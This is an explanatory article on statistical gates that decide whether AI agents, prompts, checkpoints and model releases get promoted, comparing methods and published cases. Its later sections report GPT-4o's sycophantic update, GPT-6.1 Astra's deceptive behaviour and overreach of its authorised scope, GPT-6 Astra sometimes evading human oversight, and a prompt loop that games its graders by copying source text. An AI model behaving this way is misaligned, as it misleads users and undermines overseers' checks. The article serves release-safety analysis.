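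A safer method, *Learn then Test*, starts with the highest cut-off and lowers it only while the data show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy still meets the target. The table compares the two methods for a target accuracy of 99%.

| Model and language | Promise broken, usual method | Cases decided alone, per 1,000 | Promise broken, Learn then Test | Cases decided alone, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
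| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 41% | 953 | 1.9% | 851 |
| Jev, Portuguese | 39% | 848 | 1.4% | 338 |
| Laya, not fine-tuned, English | 53% | 503 | 1.1% | 56 |

The safer method reduces the number of automatic decisions by about a tenth for the fine-tuned model and by almost nine tenths for the weakest model. A strict threshold eliminates few automatic decisions when a system is comfortably better than required, but many when it only just qualifies.

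The confidence bound covers only cases like those in the sample. Brom calls the distance between the true accuracy and the target *slack*. A gate with little slack will fall below the target after a small change in its users or their requests. When he set a cut-off for Jev on English requests with a 95% target, it met the target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. On about 3,000 new requests per language, the guarantee held in four of six cases with the safer methods, including Learn then Test. A bigger sample of the old requests would not have prevented the two failures.

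### Measured costs of strict gates

Experiments by So and colleagues on agents that lose their safeguards also show how often a significance test rejects real improvements. The researchers took two edits that had raised task success by 7.5 and 27.5 points, resampled the results in batches of 40 tasks, and recorded how often each gate would have accepted each edit. They compared these rates with those for masked deletions, which remove a safeguard without visible harm because another one still works.

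| Gate | Accepts a real gain of 7.5 points | Accepts a real gain of 27.5 points | Accepts a masked deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 96% | 100% | 63% |
| McNemar's test at 20% | 54% | 98% | 17% |
| McNemar's test at 10% | 23% | 95% | 7% |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 8% | 91% | 4% |

At the usual 5% level, the gate rejected the smaller improvement eleven times out of twelve. A gain of 7.5 points is only three tasks in a batch of 40, so the test could rarely distinguish it from chance. The strictest level would also promote a worse mix of changes than the looser ones. If small improvements and masked deletions were equally common among the proposals, the gate would accept about two improvements for each deletion at 5%, and about three at 10% or 20%.

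Gates that limit errors over a whole series are even stricter. An anytime-valid betting test, similar to PACE, accepted the smaller improvement 2% of the time and the larger one 77%. Another rule, which spread a fixed error allowance over all rounds, accepted the larger improvement 85% of the time in the first round but only 4% in round 64.

A company can freeze the safety text, as So and colleagues recommend, and then choose the significance level for everything else according to how serious ordinary errors are. Loosening the test to 20% and accepting the loss of safeguards would be a mistake.

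Zeloni and colleagues ran simulations to measure the downsides of their AGO gate, using candidates whose pass rate was 5 points below the incumbent's, equal to it, or 5 points above it. The gate calculates the probability that a candidate's pass rate is more than 3 points below the incumbent's. In its stricter setting, it promotes the candidate if that probability is below 40%, blocks it if the probability is 80% or higher, and sends anything in between to a person. The simple rule in the table promotes any candidate whose measured pass rate is at most 3 points below the incumbent's.

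| Cases per version | Worse candidates promoted: simple rule | Worse candidates promoted: AGO | Unchanged candidates held or blocked: AGO | Better candidates promoted: simple rule | Better candidates promoted: AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% | 89.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 30.0% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

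The gate promoted fewer worse candidates than the simple rule at every sample size, and with 200 cases it held back almost no better ones. It still promoted many worse ones, because even with 200 cases the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, which makes a 5-point loss hard to distinguish from one within the 3-point tolerance. AGO's looser setting, which promotes below a probability of 50%, let through 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse candidates, sometimes more than the simple rule did.

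The simulation used independent cases for the two versions. The AGO calculation ignores pairing, so it would understate the strength of the evidence if both versions ran on the same cases. Zeloni and colleagues accept this because they would rather do an unnecessary review than release a bad version.

### Costs outside the test

The invented company's plan runs both versions on 3,600 tasks, for a total of 7,200 runs. At 10 cents each, the runs cost $720, far less than the $6,000 that a 2-point improvement earns in a month. If a person has to check every answer at $3 each, the checking costs $21,600, and a 2-point improvement can't pay for it. The company would then do better to screen drafts cheaply and submit only the best one, or to look for larger improvements.

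A test also delays the candidates that pass it. If a new agent is a 2-point improvement, one more week of testing leaves about 230 customers with problems it would have solved. Suppose nine in ten of the candidates that reach this last test are improvements of that size, and the tenth is 5 points worse than the current agent and would fail an extra 2,500 customers during a month in use. A perfect test then prevents an average of 250 failures per candidate, while the delay causes about 210. The extra week prevents only slightly more failures than it causes, and with a less accurate test it could cause more than it prevents.

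Rejecting a candidate keeps the incumbent in use, with its known faults. Suppose the company requires no forbidden actions in 300 trap runs, and the candidate takes one. If the incumbent would have taken five in the same runs, rejecting the candidate keeps the more dangerous version in use. The company should put the incumbent through every check as well. If both versions fail a safety invariant, the company can do better than choose between them, for example by removing the agent's refund tool until a version passes.

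People are most tempted to relax a limit just after a popular candidate has missed it. The invented judge had a measured error rate of 4.5%, but it missed its 5% limit because the upper confidence bound was 7.7%. The company could raise the limit to 8%, but it would then accept up to 60% more wrong passes than it had considered tolerable. Or it could drop the confidence bound and compare only the measured rate with the limit, but a judge with a true error rate of exactly 5% would pass that comparison more than half the time.

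Some limits are too strict, and a company can check for this without looking at the candidate that failed, by running the incumbent as if it were a new candidate. An unchanged agent should pass the checks on protected capabilities about as often as planned. If the plan was 98% and it passes 64% of the time, the tolerance is too small for the sample. When So and colleagues tested edits that changed nothing, greedy acceptance promoted 40% of them and McNemar's test about 1%. A company that changes a limit on such evidence should apply the new one only to later candidates. Zeloni and colleagues keep every threshold in a versioned file and save a copy with each run, so nobody can relax a limit without leaving a record.

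### Losing fewer good candidates

Doubtful candidates fall in a *hold band* and go to a person for review. The the band's width should depend on the cost of each kind of error. Let P be the probability that the candidate is better, and suppose a careful review costs the company $1,200 and always gives the right answer. Promoting without a review has an expected cost of (1 − P) × $12,000, which is below $1,200 when P is above 90%. Rejecting without a review has an expected cost of P × $6,000, which is below $1,200 when P is below 20%. The company should hold every candidate with P between 20% and 90%. If it couldn't review candidates, it would promote those with P above 67%.

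By the same reasoning, AGO's stricter setting is not very strict. Promoting a candidate that has a 40% chance of being materially worse makes sense only if a false promotion costs at most 2.5 times as much as a review. If a false promotion causes a production incident that costs as much as 20 reviews, the gate should promote a candidate only when that chance is below 5%.

A wider band means more reviews, most of them for candidates that change nothing. Schultzberg cites an estimate that about 70% of nearly 5,000 effects tested on the experimentation platform Optimizely were truly zero. Suppose 70% of AGO's candidates also make no difference, and the rest are split evenly between better and worse. With 200 cases, people would review 21 of every 100 candidates, and the gate would promote about one fewer bad candidate than the simple rule. That is roughly 20 reviews per bad promotion avoided,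 even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

*More data* can settle an inconclusive check if the company planned for it. If the company tests at the 5% level, then adds the same number of new tasks and repeats the test on all of them, a candidate that is only as good as the current version gets two chances and passes about 8% of the time. Testing at the 2.5% level each time keeps the total below 5%. The invented candidate's p-value of about 0.026 is just above that level, so the company would run another 1,000 tasks. Under this plan, a candidate with a true gain of 2 points passes 63% of the time, compared with 46% for a single test on 1,000 tasks. Spotify almost always tests at planned points like this. Schultzberg prefers this approach to tests that allow a decision at any moment because it detects more real effects when results arrive in batches.

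Using *fewer blocking checks* immediately raises the pass rate of good candidates. If independent checks each pass 90% of good candidates, 81% will pass two checks and 59% will pass five. It is hard to decide which checks should stop blocking, because each may have caught bad candidates that the others would miss. For each check, the company can take a sample of the candidates that only that check rejected and put it through a reference evaluation. If most of the sample is good, the check should send candidates to review or only appear in the report.

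*Staged exposure* does part of the testing in service. The company gives the candidate to a small share of customers, compares its results with the incumbent's, and then expands the release or withdraws it. If 5% of customers get a candidate that is 5 points worse, it fails about 30 extra people in a week, while a full release would fail about 580. The standard error after a week is about 1.7 points, so a loss that size will usually be visible. A 1-point loss would probably go unnoticed even after a month, because the standard error would still be 0.8 points.

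Deciding to stop such a trial requires a correction that deciding to promote does not. If the company watches twelve measures and stops when any of them is significantly worse at the 5% level, it will stop an unchanged candidate 46% of the time, assuming independent errors. Schultzberg recommends correcting across all metrics when deciding whether to stop. The comparison itself can also go wrong, so Schultzberg and colleagues check that the experiment split users between the versions in the intended proportions.

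Because a mistake in a small trial does little harm, the company can let candidates enter it on weaker evidence and apply the strict tests only before full release. This works only for harm that the company can see quickly and undo. The 5% trial covers 2,500 conversations a month. If the candidate pays a refund to the wrong person once in 10,000 conversations, a month-long trial has a 78% chance of finishing without one of these errors. A full release would produce about five of these irreversible payments a month.

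The company should apply stricter limits for irreversible harm before any customer uses the candidate. It can require a separate approval in the payment software, hundreds of trap runs without a failure and a person's review of every near miss. It doesn't have the resources to do this for tone or response time, where a wrong promotion causes some irritation until someone restores the old prompt.

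## Gates in working pipelines and model releases

Published accounts describe working gates for prompts, agents, model checkpoints and whole model releases. The gates differ mainly in which checks can block a candidate on their own and which can be offset by good results on other checks. The written rule doesn't always determine this, because the code or the people applying it may follow a different rule.

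### A gate with five required checks

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant that a company was still testing internally. Every merge into the main code branch started a test of the new build. The test grew from 59 scenarios to 133, including ordinary requests, multi-turn research, questions about features that don't exist and attempts to extract private data.

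The gate has five checks. P95 latency is the response time that 95% of answers stay within.

| Check | Needed for promotion | Rollback below | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across a research conversation | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| P95 latency | under 15 seconds | unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
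| Answers that cite a source where one is needed | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes only builds that meet all five thresholds, so fast answers can't make up for missing sources. It rolls back any build that falls below 70% of any threshold and holds the rest for the engineers.

The 70% line works badly for some checks. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would score about 67%, so the gate would only hold it, as it would a build that missed the threshold by one point. The line makes no sense for latency, where lower is better. The published pseudocode treats latency like the other measures and rejects any value below the target. Applying it literally would have promoted none of the 38 builds, because all of them met the latency target. The recorded decisions show that the company's own software handled latency differently, but a team that copied the pseudocode would reject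 its fastest builds.

Over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. No other check failed. When Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the source check, the gate would have promoted all 38 builds. Maiorano calls the two rejected builds severe regressions, but that label rests on the same score that triggered the rollbacks, so it is not independent evidence that the gate was right.

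The safety score seems to have depended more on the test set than on the build. It was 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios and all nine with 86, 98% in all four with 88, and 96% in all eight with 106. Perhaps no release in those weeks affected safety, but the results still don't show that the check would detect a less safe build.

The gate also does not compare a candidate with the incumbent. Maiorano set the threshold for completed tasks at 80%, although earlier versions had achieved 92% to 95%. A build that completed 81% of its tasks could therefore replace one that completed 98%.

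In a separate study, two people and a judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reviewed 60 test cases without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 and passed 40. Its verdicts matched one person's on 67% of cases and the other's on 63%, with kappas of 0.17 and 0. Much of the disagreement arose because the gate had failed 16 cases for slow responses and four for routing or measurement faults, which a reader can't see in the text. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the reviewers cover different kinds of failure. The judge also failed nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented features and cut-off replies. If a reference evaluation upheld those verdicts, the judge would be worth adding as a sixth required check.

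### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a promotion table for model checkpoints. The book is one practitioner's account of training on a few GPUs, organised around failed runs. A checkpoint must pass every check, but not every failure has the same consequence.

| Check | Requirement | If the checkpoint fails it |
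|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Beats the base model by more than run-to-run variation | Do not promote |
| Test size | At least 500 cases | Test again |
| Base model's score | Comes from the same test script | Block |
| Entropy | Above a floor set for the model family | Run further tests |
| Reward variance | Has not collapsed towards zero | Block |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Below a ceiling set from stable runs | Block if the score has risen |
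| Malformed outputs and tool calls | About 5% at most | Block |

Entropy measures how varied the model's choices of the next word are. When it falls, the model may soon give nearly identical answers. Reward variance measures how much the rewards differ across several attempts at one task. If they don't differ at all, the model learns nothing from that task.

Verma decided against an entropy veto because the held-out score of some runs kept rising while entropy was low. Low entropy blocks a checkpoint only if the reward variance has also collapsed and the held-out score has not improved. But either of those failures alone prevents promotion, so entropy never decides the outcome. Low entropy only leads to more testing, which is sensible because the warning is ambiguous.

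A checkpoint with excessive KL from the reference model is never promoted, even though the KL check itself blocks only checkpoints whose scores have risen. The held-out check blocks those whose scores have not.

The table has two gaps for a team that wants to replace a model already in use. It compares the checkpoint with the base model, so if the base model scores 40% and the incumbent 60%, a checkpoint that scores 50% can pass. It also has no safety test. Verma's four-week plan for a web-browsing agent ends with a test that combines safety and task success, but it counts that week as complete once one real request runs from start to finish. That request can show that the model and the serving software use the same format, but it is almost no evidence about safety.

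Verma advises fixing the thresholds before training and letting software apply them. Verma sets the minimum at 500 cases because a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test was extended to 500.

### Graders that can be outvoted

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* is a tutorial with code for readers to adapt. Its example agent summarises sections of a drug-approval document, and another model rewrites the agent's prompt whenever a summary fails. Four graders score each summary from 0 to 1. Three of them measure how many of the section's chemical names the summary keeps, how close it is to 100 words, and how similar it is to the source text. The fourth is a GPT-4.1 judge. The pass mark is 0.8 for chemical names and 0.85 for the others.

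A summary passes if at least three of the four graders pass it or if its average score reaches 0.85, so no single grader can block it. A summary that leaves out every chemical name can pass on the other three measures. A summary can also pass on its average when three graders fail it. For example, a score of 1 for chemical names and 0.84 on each of the other measures averages 0.88.

In the tutorial's sample run, the loop's final prompt for the summariser includes the instruction "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret, synthesize" and requires every detail of the source in its original order. Copying preserves the chemical names and keeps the output similar to the source. Only the length grader directly penalises copying, and the other graders can outvote it.

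This prompt passed the last two sections with averages of 0.737 and 0.750. Neither average is high enough to pass on its own or for all four graders to have passed, so exactly three must have passed each time. The output doesn't show which one failed, but length is the most likely. If a summary has to be short, the length grader should be able to block it.

A later version of the code also compares models, and there a new prompt needs a pass from all four graders. But the code also saves any candidate that meets the looser rule as a fallback, and it can install that fallback at the end of the run even if it failed the strict test.

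Missing results can also raise a prompt's pass rate. In the printed output of this version, the grading service timed out on one attempt, and the next line shows that the prompt passed. The code calculates the pass rate only from graders that have returned a score, so one pass and three missing results would count as 100%. The AGO gate has a "not evaluable" state for such failures.

OpenAI calls the example simplified and recommends more guardrails and human approval for production. A team that adapts the code should also decide which graders can block promotion.

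### A baseline that one lucky run can change

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) audits a system that improves the recommendation models in a gaming-community app owned by NetEase. Language models propose changes and write the code, while fixed software trains the resulting models, scores them and selects what to keep. The audit covers 1,586 completed evaluations for two of the app's feeds.

The software combines several offline measures into a weighted score and separately limits how much a candidate can lose on each protected measure. A candidate that exceeds any of these limits fails, however high its score. Otherwise, the software makes a candidate with a large gain the new baseline, stores one with a smaller gain for possible later use, and rejects the rest.

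The system's weakness was how it measured the gain. The software could raise its threshold to a multiple of the normal variation between runs, but the audited configuration had this noise calibration switched off, and the archive held no suitable noise measurements. A single run with a gain above a fixed floor could therefore change the baseline for every later experiment.

Because the records of past thresholds are incomplete, the audit applies a common floor of 0.001 to all results. The middle half of the measured changes spanned about 0.0013 in one feed and 0.0012 in the other, so the floor was no larger than the ordinary spread of results. Evaluations crossed the floor 4.7% of the time in the first feed and 8.5% in the second. About 70 evaluations changed the baseline.

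It's impossible to tell from those rates how many of the changes were real improvements. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0006, a change with no effect would cross the floor 4.8% of the time. The noise may have been smaller, but the archive has too few repeated runs to tell, and the audit includes no estimate of false promotions. The audit's term for this danger is a *KEEP ratchet*, after the software's name for accepting a change. The baseline moves only when a candidate appears to beat it, so the record looks like steady progress even if some of the gains came from luck.

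Engineers then choose which candidates go into an online test, and people decide on full release in a launch review. These steps make a lucky candidate less likely to reach every user, but the lucky change stays in the baseline that the search continues to build on.

Nine launch reviews reported gains, such as more time spent on content, for candidates that engineers had selected. Readers can't tell from the audit how many other candidates failed online, or trace the launched versions back to their offline tests. Detailed results for the protected measures survive for only part of one feed, so outsiders can't check whether the software enforced its vetoes throughout. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a promising AutoLR run before it changes the baseline, and making no change when the noise is unknown. They have not tested either safeguard.

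### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

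OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in small A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which no release test measured. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

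The users in the A/B tests acted as a judge with a systematic error. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests measured the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences between answers, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well however large the test was.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A gate therefore has to test the complete candidate even if each part has already passed.

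Before this release, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used evaluations of hallucination and deception more for tracking progress than for deciding launches. Afterwards, it said it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to the release process.

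Giving every tester a veto would block too many good models, so when an objection is vague, it is better to pause the release while someone turns the objection into a test. For instance, OpenAI could have counted how often the old and new versions endorsed a user's clearly bad plan.

The account doesn't include the evaluation scores, the size of the A/B tests or the number of testers who dissented, so outsiders can tell that OpenAI overrode a warning but not how strong the warning was.

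### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision, the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests.

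NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also reports that the candidate had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. That progress did not outweigh the failures, as would be the case under a conjunctive rule. But Jain also spoke of a trade-off on safety and alignment, and an average that gave safety enough weight could have led to the same decision. The reports give no scores or pass marks that would show which kind of rule OpenAI used.

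The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a release. The company also had other reasons for caution. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a pause in training and a forthcoming Senate hearing. Anthropic released a competing model the same day, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin, but any pressure this created to relax the limits did not change the decision.

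Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed its decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra before launch but gave no new release date. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning. If the developers train against the tests the model failed, they will need new ones. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra stays in use. OpenAI had already warned that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade human oversight.

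The public evidence comes from OpenAI's internal tests and statements. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety verification. An outside examiner could check whether OpenAI set its limits before testing and counted every result, and could also look at the models that passed. One refusal to release a model shows that OpenAI can stop a release, but not how often it approves models it should have stopped.

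### Approval and override

Human review adds a required check if people can only refuse candidates that the rule has passed, but it can weaken the gate if they can also promote candidates that the rule has not passed. AutoLR's engineers can refuse a candidate before it reaches users, much as the judge in Wahi's PROCTOR can refuse a draft. Maiorano's engineers can promote a held build, although no build was held during the study. In the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's decision-makers had to weigh testers' impressions against good metrics, and the account mentions no rule for resolving such a conflict.

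If a check is faulty, for example because it rejects fast builds, people should repair it and run both versions through the gate again. Promoting the candidate as an exception leaves the fault in the gate and gives the next team a precedent for ignoring it.
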